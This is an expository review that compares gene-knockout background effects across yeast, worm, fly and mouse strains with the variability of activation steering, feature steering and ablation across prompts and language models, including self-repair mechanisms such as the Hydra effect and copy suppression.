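Most yeast knockouts do not kill the cell but may slow its growth, and background effects are more common among these knockouts. Galardini, Busby and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes*, grew 3,786 deletion mutants in four strains under 38 conditions, including heat, various drugs and a shortage of amino acids. They measured growth by colony size and compared it with the product of the separate effects of the deletion and the condition. A phenotype in their study is therefore an unusual resistance or sensitivity to a condition. On average, 18.5% of these phenotypes changed between two strains, and only 9 to 24% of each strain's phenotypes held in all four.

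Sign reversals were rare. Of the phenotypes that changed between two strains, 3 to 5% switched between resistance and sensitivity, which is less than 1% of all phenotypes for an average pair of strains. The strongest reversal involved MET5. Without this gene, two of the strains grew very badly when short of amino acids, while S288C became more resistant. The supposedly normal S288C background already lacked another gene, MET17, and Galardini and colleagues suggest that the two deletions interact.

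Mullis, Matsui and colleagues (2018), in *The complex underpinnings of genetic background effects*, looked for background effects among the offspring of a cross between two yeast strains. They knocked out 47 genes that affect how the cell packages and reads its DNA, one at a time, and asked whether the offspring without the gene varied more in growth than the offspring with it. Seven knockouts, or 15%, passed the test. It misses some background effects, however. If y is an individual's growth with the gene intact and Δ is the effect of the knockout in that individual, then

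Var(y + Δ) = Var(y) + Var(Δ) + 2 Cov(y, Δ)

When a knockout harms the fastest-growing offspring most, the covariance is negative and can cancel the variance that Δ adds. The offspring then differ widely in their response to the knockout without varying more in growth. The true share among these 47 genes is therefore probably above 15%.

For the seven knockouts, Mullis and colleagues mapped 1,086 interactions with variable places in the genome, across ten growth environments. In 89% of them, the effect depended on two or more such places jointly. Only 29% of the interactions were detectable in a second environment, even with a more lenient test. These results differ from the cases in which a single modifier gene rescued cells that had lost an essential gene. To predict a knockout's effect in one of these yeast cells, someone would need to know which combinations of variants matter in that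 environment, as well as which variants the cell has.

Goldstein and Ehrenreich collect similar results from other screens. Johnson and colleagues put 710 mutations into the offspring of a yeast cross and found evidence of background effects for as many as 32%. In fruit flies, Chari and Dworkin examined 723 deletions, each of which removed one copy of a stretch of chromosome, and 146 of them (20%) altered the wing differently in two strains. In the worm *C. elegans*, Vu and colleagues used RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity without altering the gene. They found that 247 of 1,353 genes (18%) affected development or reproduction differently in two strains. Paaby and colleagues tested 29 worm genes in 55 wild isolates, and the effects of all 29 varied. But they chose these genes for their role in the embryo, so the result is weak evidence about the average gene.

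### A screen with 169 genotypes

Hale, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *Genome-scale analysis of interactions between genetic perturbations and natural variation*, tested many genes in many genotypes. They used 169 offspring of the cross that Mullis and colleagues had studied. Instead of deleting genes, they turned them down with CRISPR interference, in which a short guide molecule leads a protein to the start of a gene, where the protein blocks the cell from reading it. Each yeast cell carried one DNA barcode for its genotype and another for its guide, so the researchers could grow all the cells together for ten generations and work out how well each combination grew from the changing frequency of its barcode pair. They measured about 875,000 combinations of guide and genotype.

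On average across the genotypes, 1,536 of the guides, targeting 787 genes, clearly slowed growth. For 460 of these genes (58%), at least one guide's effect differed between genotypes. Predicting these differences from a genotype's normal growth rate is part of the question of how to correct for context, as are the four "hub" places in the genome that interacted with many guides.

Of the 1,536 effective guides, 699 had variable effects. Hale and colleagues could not tell the effects of the other 54% apart across the genotypes. This guide count is compatible with the count of 460 genes because each gene had about two effective guides on average, and one variable guide was enough to include the gene.

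Thus more than half of the guides that worked had roughly the same effect in every genotype, as far as an unusually large experiment could detect. This is strong evidence that measuring an effect in one strain can help predict it in others. The experiment could still have missed some dependence on genetic background, because all 169 genotypes descend from two parents and contain only the differences between those two strains. Small differences in the effect of a weak guide are also hard to detect. The effects of more harmful guides varied more between genotypes, although Hale and colleagues warn that part of this is measurement noise, because harmful guides leave few cells to count.

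### Why the estimates run from 5% to 89%

Set side by side, the screens differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| Screen | Backgrounds | What could differ | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowell and colleagues, yeast | 2 strains | survival | 6% of genes essential in either strain |
| *The modifiers that cause changes in gene essentiality*, yeast | 18 isolates | survival | about 5% of the essential genes tested |
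| Mullis and colleagues, yeast | offspring of one cross | spread of growth | 15% of 47 genes |
| Vu and colleagues, worm | 2 strains | development, reproduction | 18% of 1,353 genes |
| Galardini and colleagues, yeast | 4 strains | response to a condition | 18.5% of phenotypes per pair |
| Chari and Dworkin, fly | 2 strains | wing shape | 20% of 723 deletions |
| Johnson and colleagues, yeast | offspring of one cross | growth | up to 32% of 710 mutations |
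| Hale and colleagues, yeast | 169 offspring of one cross | growth | 58% of 787 genes with a clear effect |

The lowest figures for background effects come from recording only whether each strain lives or dies. A knockout that slows growth by a tenth in one strain and by half in another counts as having no background effect, because both strains survive. The advantage of this measure is that a difference in survival remains under any change of scale, while a graded interaction can disappear.

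As more strains are compared, the number of genes whose effect varies between them can only grow. In the transposon study, two strains differed on average in whether 136 genes were essential, and 567 genes varied across all 16 strains. Comparing two strains may fairly estimate how often the next strain will differ, but it poorly estimates how many genes have the same effect throughout a species.

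The choice of denominator causes the largest jump in the share of knockouts whose effects vary between strains. Most knockouts have no measurable effect under laboratory conditions, and a knockout that has no effect in any strain cannot differ between strains. If 250 out of 1,000 knockouts have an effect and 200 of those effects vary, the share is 20% of all knockouts and 80% of those with an effect. Goldstein and Ehrenreich put the range at 15 to 32% when they count every mutation tested, and as high as 74 to 89% when they leave out those with no measurable effect. Hale and colleagues found varying effects for 460 genes, which is 58% of the genes with a clear effect and 27% of the 1,721 they targeted.

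The higher range is more useful, since nobody relies on an intervention that has no effect, but it is also easier to inflate. If a gene qualifies by having an effect in any one strain, a measurement error in one strain creates both an apparent effect and an apparent difference between strains. Hale and colleagues avoided this by choosing guides on their average effect across all genotypes. That rule can make the figure too low, because it excludes guides that do harm in only a few genotypes or whose effects cancel out. For knockouts with a clear effect on growth, the true figure is probably between their 58% and the 89%, and most of the differences are in the size of the effect, not its sign.

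### Differences in the intervention itself

All these counts assume that the researchers made the same change in every background. Often they did not quite manage it.

Collections of deletion mutants deteriorate over time. Galardini and colleagues remade 16 of their deletions in each strain and compared the new mutants with the old ones, which should have had the same phenotypes. In three strains, at most 2.7% of the phenotypes differed. In S288C, whose collection is the oldest, 17.6% differed, probably because the stored mutants had picked up further mutations, some of which made up for the missing gene. S288C also shared the smallest fraction of its phenotypes with the other strains, 58% on average, probably partly because its collection had deteriorated. Three of the six pairs of strains include S288C, so the overall figure of 18.5% is probably somewhat too high.

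Methods that silence or cut genes can work better in one strain than in another. RNA interference varies in strength between worm strains, and Goldstein and Ehrenreich accept the worm results only because both groups allowed for this. Hale and colleagues checked for the problem directly and found that when a guide's target site differed between the two parents, the guide slowed growth less in offspring with the mismatched version, as expected if it no longer attached properly. They excluded all such guides from the analysis. They also argue that if silencing in general worked better in some genotypes than in others, most guides would have had variable effects, and most did not.

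Wang and colleagues disrupted 5,630 genes in ten yeast strains and classed 75% of them as strain-specific to some degree. This claim looks the most open to doubt. They first tested their cutting system on one gene in 25 strains, found that its efficiency varied, and kept the ten strains where it worked more than 70% of the time. But the share of genes whose disruption appeared harmful still ranged from 19.8% to 84.7% across strains. One strain is unlikely to have four times as many useful genes as another, so the assay was probably more sensitive in some strains. A gene whose disruption does the same harm in every strain would then look strain-specific.

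Steering experiments are easier to repeat because researchers can add exactly the same vector on every prompt, and a stored model doesn't mutate as a laboratory strain can.

### Whether work on a single strain misleads

Tautz and colleagues fault the approach they call classical genetics, which defines a gene by what happens when somebody breaks it. If breaking the gene has different results in different strains, its definition depends on which strain the laboratory uses. They point out that some healthy people carry two null copies of a gene whose loss causes severe disease in most others. They also argue that ordinary variation in a trait rarely comes from single genes. A study of height in 5.4 million people found more than 12,000 variants, each with a tiny effect. Geneticists have now identified all seven genes behind Mendel's pea traits, but a study that helped identify them also examined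 72 other pea traits and found that several or many genes contributed to them.

The same fact also makes a strong case for uniform strains. *Mutant Mice and Neuroscience* (1997), a set of recommendations from a conference on genetic background in mice, notes that nobody usually knows which other genes modify a mutation's effect. Researchers who compare two mutants should therefore keep both in the same background.

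Tautz and colleagues accept much of this. They call the success of classical genetics "stellar" and credit it with much of what biologists know about the chemistry of life. They also admit that the statistical study of many small effects cannot yet explain how any single gene works. They object to how funding is distributed and how far people extend the results. They want new institutes for experiments that involve natural variation, some with more than 10,000 animals or plants.

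Judging by the screens, studying a single strain is a good way to discover that a gene can affect a trait and how it does so. It is a poor way to estimate the size of the effect in other strains, and in a small share of cases it gives the wrong sign. The same kind of experiment can serve both aims. In the crosses with Cacna1c and Chd8, the researchers compared mutants with normal mice within each strain to isolate the effect of the mutation, then repeated the comparison across 30 or more strains to see how far the result extended. The search for essential genes in 18 yeast isolates relied on a collection of mutants that geneticists had built in the standard laboratory strain.

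Palmer, an author of both the 30-strain experiment and the 2026 call for change, has never argued for abandoning the mouse. Palmer told BioWorld that "a single strain is probably not enough" and that nobody was suggesting 30, but declined to say how many would be enough because that depends on too many factors.

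## The same steering on different inputs and in different models

Each prompt is a new background for a steering vector. Researchers can run the same prompt with and without the vector, whereas geneticists can't observe the same mouse with and without a mutation. There is therefore plenty of nearly noise-free evidence on how steering's effects vary across inputs. Evidence across models is scarcer and harder to interpret, because a new model usually needs a new vector.

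### Forty behaviours, one input at a time

Early work on steering mostly reported a vector's average effect over a test set. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input separately. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most of which a language model had written to probe the behaviour and professed personality of chatbots. They built a vector from part of each set and tested it on other questions from the same set, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each input, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁺, minus the logit of the opposite answer, y⁻, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds of y⁺ over y⁻. An input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable.

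The slopes varied widely within all 40 sets, and every set included some negative ones. They clustered around a high value in a set about corrigibility, but formed two groups in a set about short-sighted choices, both some distance from the median. In several sets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, and many behaviours had such a low median slope that Tan and colleagues call them unsteerable.

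The rate of these reversals can't be compared directly with the much lower rate in yeast. Galardini and colleagues found that less than 1% of yeast phenotypes changed sign between an average pair of strains, but a phenotype had to pass a statistical test in both strains to count as reversed. A network gives the same numbers every time, so Tan and colleagues could count any slope below zero, however slight. The vector probably has almost no effect on some of the inputs they count as anti-steerable. The sets with two separate groups are better evidence of real reversals, at least where one whole group lies below zero.

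Part of the variation came from the letters labelling the answer options. Many vectors worked better when the wanted answer had one particular letter, even though shuffling the options should have cancelled any simple difference between the letters in the vector. The better letter varied with the behaviour, and was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. In the datasets with yes-or-no answers, how well the vectors worked also depended on whether the wanted answer was "Yes" or "No".

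A bias of this kind can produce anti-steerable inputs by itself. Suppose a vector's slope is s + b when the wanted answer is A and s − b when it is B. If b is larger than s, every question whose wanted answer is B is anti-steerable. That is half of all the questions, even though the average slope is s, which is positive. In some question sets, the answer letter and the yes-or-no wording explained much of the variance in slope, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

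Braun tested whether the training prompts explain why some behaviours steer badly, using seven versions of the prompt for each of 36 behaviours from the same collection, all in Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting vectors pointed in distinctly different directions but steered about equally well on the whole. A behaviour that steered well with one version also tended to steer well with the others. Rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly, and Braun attributes the difference between behaviours to the geometry of the activations. The result also makes it hard to treat a steering vector as the counterpart of one gene, since several quite different vectors can each serve as the direction for the same behaviour.

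### A test that changes only the labels

When a vector makes "C" more likely, it may be promoting the meaning of option C or the letter itself. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated these two effects by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stood for. Their main questions came from NormBank, a database of social norms in which the same behaviour in the same setting can be taboo, normal or expected, depending on other circumstances. They built vectors to move answers up this scale, for example from taboo to expected, using questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then steered with the same vectors under all six assignments of the letters, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

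A vector that acts on meaning should favour "expected" whichever letter that option now has, while one that acts on letters should still favour C. The figures below are changes in the log-likelihood of the favoured answer relative to the disfavoured one, after Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length.

| A, B and C stand for | Push towards the intended meaning | Push towards the original letter |
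|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| expected, taboo, normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| normal, expected, taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

Judging from the table, roughly a fifth of the vectors' original effect depended on what the answers meant, and four fifths on which letter they had. Over all six assignments, each letter stands for each meaning equally often, so a push on letters alone would average zero in the column for meaning, and vice versa. The column for meaning averages 1.0 and the column for letters 3.6, which add up to 4.6, almost exactly the effect under the original labels.

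The letter effect also appeared, more weakly, with other labels. A vector built to favour C favoured Z when the options were labelled X, Y and Z, and 3 when they were labelled 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed an option's label more closely than its row. Gao and colleagues found the directions in which the activations most affect the choice between labels. The part of each vector along those directions accounted for 15% of its squared length and 96% of the letter effect. Removing that part did not make the vectors follow meaning any better.

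The pattern varied across models and tasks. In Qwen, the steering effect on NormBank followed meaning more than letters once Gao and colleagues also varied the labels and the order of the rows. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the effect followed the letters in three models and again followed the meaning in Qwen. On a third task, which asks whether an action is bad, all right or good, the effect across the models followed the meaning under all five new assignments. That last result may be due as much to the layer as to the task, because Gao and colleagues steered in the middle of the network for the third task and about three quarters of the way up for the other two. On NormBank, too, the effect no longer followed letters more than meaning when they steered halfway up.

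They built these vectors with fixed letters, so the fourfold dominance of letters shows the risk of making vectors without shuffling. It does not measure the fault in vectors like those of Tan and colleagues, who did shuffle. Still, both studies found an effect of letters that researchers testing a single format would have attributed to the behaviour.

The measured effect of a steering vector can also depend on the format of the question. Gao and colleagues rebuilt three of the original contrastive vectors for Llama 2 and compared their effects on two-option questions and on written replies, which three language models graded. The refusal vector strongly favoured refusal on the two-option questions but did not increase it in the replies. The sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy on the questions but clearly increased it in the replies. The two tests used different steering strengths,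 which could account for some of the disagreement, but anyone who ran only one test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the vectors.

### Inputs on which the model already leans the wrong way

Letters cannot explain every reversal, because Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, scored the text of whole answers and still found that a vector's effect changed sign with the model's initial preference. They averaged the difference between the model's states after correct and after wrong answers, and added the resulting vector to Gemma 3 4B, a small model without chat training. The vector gave the larger boost to whichever answer already had the higher probability, whether it was correct or wrong. This happened on questions about both social bias and safety.

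They propose that the vector represents an answer's probability under the model, which matches correctness only where the model is usually right. An answer's "basin" is the set of all continuations that give it, and the basin's mass m is their total probability. For two answers a and b, the hypothesis predicts that steering with a positive strength moves log(m(a)/m(b)) further from zero, making the more probable answer even more probable relative to the other.

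Simple sharpening would have this effect. If steering multiplies every log-ratio by 1.5, a correct answer that starts at 70% against one alternative rises to 78%, and one that starts at 30% falls to 22%. In both cases the vector makes the likelier answer more likely, so its effect on correctness depends on whether that answer was right.

Yu and colleagues support this reading with linear probes, which are trained to predict something from a weighted sum of activations. They trained a probe only on pairs of wrong answers, teaching it to rank the more probable one higher. On new science questions, the answer it ranked first was correct 78% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B. Choosing the answer with the highest average log probability per token was right only 50% of the time. A direction can therefore look like a representation of correctness while tracking the model's preferences.

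The steering evidence comes from one small model and two sets of questions, so it is too early to say how many anti-steerable inputs this explains. If it explains many, that is bad for control, because steering would fail most often on questions the model was already getting wrong.

### Changing an answer and changing what the model computes from

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compares two kinds of intervention. The effect of a vector that only promotes certain outputs will depend on what those outputs mean in the current prompt. If an intervention instead changes a value the model goes on to use, its effect should adapt to the prompt automatically.

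The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on a puzzle in which a sequence of moves changes a state, and the model writes out the state after each move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers altered the model's internal representation of that bit but left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from the altered value, it should predict the state that the next move produces from the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the predicted state changed to match. The result also held in Mistral 7B, at 93% and 94%.

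The edit's final effect thus depends heavily on the input, which is what makes it useful, but the edit always means that the bit now has the other value. It also differs from ordinary steering in a way that probably matters, because a steering vector is fixed, while the edit adds the average difference between the altered state and the current one, so its direction reverses depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1.

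The same study then examined function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. Adding a function vector to the model's activations on a prompt with jumbled examples can make the model do the task. In the two cases tested, the vectors that worked were much longer than the activation change that proper examples cause at the layer where the vector is added, 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At these lengths, they had more than half the effect of copying in the activations from the proper prompt at every later layer. They had less than 2% of that effect when shortened to the length of the change that proper examples cause.

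Relabelling the outputs exposed the same weakness that Gao and colleagues found. When the prompt assigned new labels, the unsteered models followed them, but part of the steering effect still favoured the old label. The study covers only one task and one layer in each model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so weaker vectors may behave differently.

### Features with the wrong name

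Sparse autoencoder features are found without labelled answers, but each one still needs a description of what it represents. A second language model usually writes this description after reading texts on which the feature is active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked some of these descriptions in Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer.

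Their first feature, from layer 18, behaved much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature had in Claude. It was active on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A feature in layer 29 also had the description "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

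Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on the word "exposure" even in a sentence about photography. Turning it down suppressed the word there too. The feature named after Morocco responded to words containing "mor".

These features behaved consistently. Turning down the "coff" feature suppresses a fragment of spelling whatever the topic, and its effect seems to depend on context only if one believes the feature's description. Similarly, the vectors in the relabelling test had a fairly steady effect on letters and an unsteady one on meanings. Some apparent background effects in steering are therefore naming errors, which a better name would remove without changing the network or the vector.

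Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate problems and do not claim that the examples are typical. Their autoencoders are also far smaller than the one with 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues used, and having fewer features probably means that more unrelated uses of a word are combined into one feature. They also found that steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers often did little. The strength that worked differed from feature to feature, which makes it hard to choose in advance.

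### Where steering was steady

Ronge and colleagues also found features that worked as described on every prompt they show. A feature for regret and sadness made the model's output melancholy even when the prompt began with the best thing that had ever happened to the speaker. A feature for phrases like "would have" filled answers with hypotheticals, including an answer about photosynthesis. A feature for lists turned the photosynthesis answer into a labelled list.

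Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) ran a larger test in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steering models that were summarizing texts from three collections. The vectors effectively controlled which topic a summary focused on, as well as its sentiment, toxicity and readability. The main failure Braun and colleagues reported was that the text degenerated into repetition at high steering strengths.

In all these cases, the property can appear in many places in the text. Any sentence of a sad story can be sad, so a vector that has no effect on one word can still affect later ones. The answer to a two-option question depends on a single token, so any tendency of the vector to favour one letter directly affects the result. Steering also succeeds more easily when the goal is more of some quality rather than a particular answer.

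But a spread-out property is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable steering. Corrigibility steered well on the two-option questions of Tan and colleagues, while the refusal vector that Gao and colleagues tested had no clear effect on written replies. The edit to the puzzle state was reliable because its designers had located the value that the model uses in its next step.

A behaviour that steers well under one prompt will probably also steer well under another, on average over its questions. Tan and colleagues modified the user's message or the system prompt with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and steered with vectors from a different prompt. The rank correlation between behaviours' steerability in the original setting and in the new ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat worse between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved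 differently. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

### The same method in many models

A steering vector from Llama has no useful effect when added to Qwen, because the two models learned their coordinates separately and the thousandth number in one has nothing to do with the thousandth in the other. Researchers who compare models therefore use the same method to make a separate vector for each. In genetic terms, both the strain (the model) and the mutation (the vector) change, so a difference in outcome could come from either.

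Even so, Tan and colleagues found that the behaviours that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under altered ones. Because the models differ in size, architecture and training, they conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That is a strong conclusion to draw from only two models. A rank correlation also compares only the order of the behaviours, which could be identical in two models even if steering worked half as well in one of them.

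Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They examined function vectors and the closely related task vectors, which replace the state at one layer with the state from a prompt that contains worked examples. The 11 tasks included finding antonyms, forming the past tense, naming capitals and translating. For each model and task, they measured how much of the model's accuracy with five worked examples the vector could recover when the prompt had none.

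| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The entries are shares of all combinations of model and task. They show the methods at their best, because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result for each combination after searching over layers and, in the second row, also over strengths and numbers of attention heads. Even then, steering recovered less than half of the accuracy in a quarter of the combinations. The best settings also differed between models. On the task of naming capitals, a function vector had little effect on Mistral 7B until it was built from 128 attention heads, although the method is based on the assumption that a handful of heads encode the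 task.

A third method, DoLa, shows more clearly how a result can depend on the model first used to obtain it. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, without adding a vector, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges late. The original experiments used only first-generation Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed a gain in that generation, from 26% to 32% of questions answered correctly on a test of truthfulness. But DoLa made no difference in Llama 2 7B, and in Qwen 2 72B accuracy fell from 44% to 39%. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers often rose at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

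Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, attention type and other design features explained the differences between models, and found no clear pattern. Size may help with one method, task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues. The kind of behaviour or task partly predicts how well steering will work, and translation out of English was also harder to steer than most other tasks in the larger study. But how well steering will work in a new model is hard to predict from results in an old one, so the only safe course is to test it in the new model.

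### A model and its fine-tuned version

The closest match to deleting the same gene in two strains of yeast would be to take a vector from one model and add it, unaltered, to a fine-tuned version of that model. The two versions share their architecture and coordinates, and most of their weights differ only slightly, so the vector would be the same intervention in both.

Da Silva and colleagues compared several base models with versions that had received further training, but made new vectors for each version. Further training made function vectors more effective on average, especially where they had worked badly in the base model, but made task vectors less effective. Because the vectors changed along with the weights, the comparison cannot show whether a vector made for the base model would have kept its effect after further training.

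The experiment by Panickssery and colleagues is closer to the genetic design. Adding a refusal vector to a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat lowered its refusal score, which shows that a vector's effect can reverse when the model's weights differ modestly. But a single surprising result for one behaviour is little evidence of how common such reversals are, which developers would need to know if they fine-tune a model after someone has built vectors for it.

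### The most extreme row in 22 models

Ablation is another way to compare models, because researchers can use the same rule to choose which part to remove from each. Tzanakakis and colleagues did this in 22 models, 16 trained on text and six on DNA. The last step of a feed-forward layer multiplies its units by a table of weights, and each row determines one coordinate of what the layer adds to the residual stream. A few rows produce far larger outputs than the others. The researchers chose one such row in each model before measuring any effect, set it to zero and recorded the change in the model's loss, which is its average error on the kind of prediction it was trained to make.

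Removing the chosen row changed the loss by between −0.79% and +698.87%. One model improved slightly, while the loss of SmolLM2 1.7B, a small text model, rose to eight times its normal value. Most models were near the lower end of the range. In 20 of the 22 models, removing the chosen row did more damage than the median for five random rows from the same layer, but the median difference was only 0.88 percentage points.

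No structural property of the row reliably predicted the damage. How strongly a single pattern of inputs dominates the row's computation had a correlation of 0.07 with the damage. The overall size of the row's weights had a correlation of 0.44 across all the models, but that correlation disappeared among the ten text models that predict the next token, where the comparison is fairest. Removing rows with large weights but without the extreme outputs was mostly harmless.

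In all 20 models where Tzanakakis and colleagues could check, the chosen row still had the largest output in its layer on each of 24 further inputs. The row's importance, however, varied enormously between models, so someone who had studied only SmolLM2 would have wrongly concluded that such rows are essential in general.

The range exaggerates the effect of background in one respect. The 22 rows are the most conspicuous candidates in separately trained networks, whereas a gene in two strains of yeast is nearly the same part. The models' losses also measure different tasks. The census included only one row per model, so a model with a harmless candidate could have a critical row elsewhere. When the researchers later removed 36 rows one at a time from the same layer of SmolLM2, removing a second row raised the error by 287%, while removing a row with a larger output raised it by only 2%.

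In one of the DNA models, GENERator, almost all the damage came from removing the row at a single position in the input, although the row was active throughout the sequence. Removing the row everywhere raised the loss from 6.39 to 8.75. Removing it only at the token that marks the beginning of a sequence raised the loss to 8.72, and removing it everywhere else left the loss at 6.39.

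## Compensation by the rest of the system

In most of the 22 models that Tzanakakis and colleagues examined, removing the row with the most extreme output hardly changed the loss. The row may have done very little, or it may have done a lot and later layers made up for its absence. Geneticists face the same ambiguity when a knockout has no visible phenotype.

Compensation also matters for steering, because a network that offsets the removal of a signal may offset its addition too. The effect on control depends on when the compensation arises. The opposing influence may exist before the intervention, appear in response to it during the same run or lifetime, or develop later, through further training in networks or new mutations over generations of organisms.

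### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers can measure a layer's contribution to an answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also removes information that later layers use.

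McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most layers and prompts in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less. These changes were strongest for the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

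A toy model in the same paper shows why such results are hard to interpret. Suppose a part's output x normally equals some input u, and the network's output is y = x + f, where f comes from other parts. In one circuit, a later part always cancels x (f = −x), so y is zero with or without the ablation. In another, f is zero while x is intact, but a spare part makes f equal to u when x is missing, so y is always u. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both circuits, although x has no effect on the output of the first and normally supplies the whole output of the second.

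In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for compensation in ordinary text by ablating single attention heads in several families of models. They call this compensation self-repair and measure it as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the total effect of ablating the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 without the head, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but rarely complete. It varied so much between tokens that, for some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation. On some tokens, the model predicted better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

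They did identify two causes, one of which is the final normalisation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shortens the final state by 2%. Normalisation then scales the remaining 9.5 up to 9.7, restoring about 0.2 of the lost 0.5 without any change in the later layers' outputs. They roughly estimate that this restores 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The effect also depends on the method of ablation. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, setting its output to zero shortened the state every time, while replacing it with the head's output on other text did so 91% of the time.

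They call the other cause anti-erasure. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama 7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the last-layer neuron that compensated most restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differed between prompts, however. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens.

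### A head that suppresses copying

Anti-erasure requires a part that subtracts from the answer during normal operation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already identified a useful one in GPT-2 Small. The model's early layers tend to complete "All's fair in love and" with "love", because the word has just appeared. A head in layer 10 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, leaving more probability for "war". This kind of suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text and makes the model less overconfident. If a researcher ablates the parts that copy, the head has less to suppress and subtracts less.

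McDougall and colleagues tested this on sentences that the model should complete with one of two names. Three heads normally copy the right name. When the researchers ablated all three, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had contributed little before the ablation but then began to copy the name. Backup heads attend less to a name when the usual heads are copying it.

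Copy suppression also helps explain why a model would be robust to having layers ablated, which puzzled McGrath and colleagues because nobody ablates layers in normal use. Google DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and that some researchers had suspected was the cause. A suppressing head is useful even when nothing is missing, so a model could learn one without dropout.

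### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued that self-repair has a single explanation. An ablation tests only one value of the ablated component, which is not enough to tell whether another component is a backup that switches on or one that responds in proportion to the change. They therefore varied the value in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, with one true and the other false. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that supplied 53 to 57% of the margin.

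Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. The researchers set the neuron to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2

and call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint and does not distinguish true from false. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal is reversed.

Rearranging the formula gives the dose of any ablation that fixes the neuron at a value v:

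λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, which doubles the signal that the ablation should have removed. Setting the neuron to its average over many statements gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can be large when a and a′ are close together, because it is calculated by dividing by their difference. An ordinary ablation therefore gives each prompt a different dose, which the researcher has not chosen, and this alone could make self-repair look noisy.

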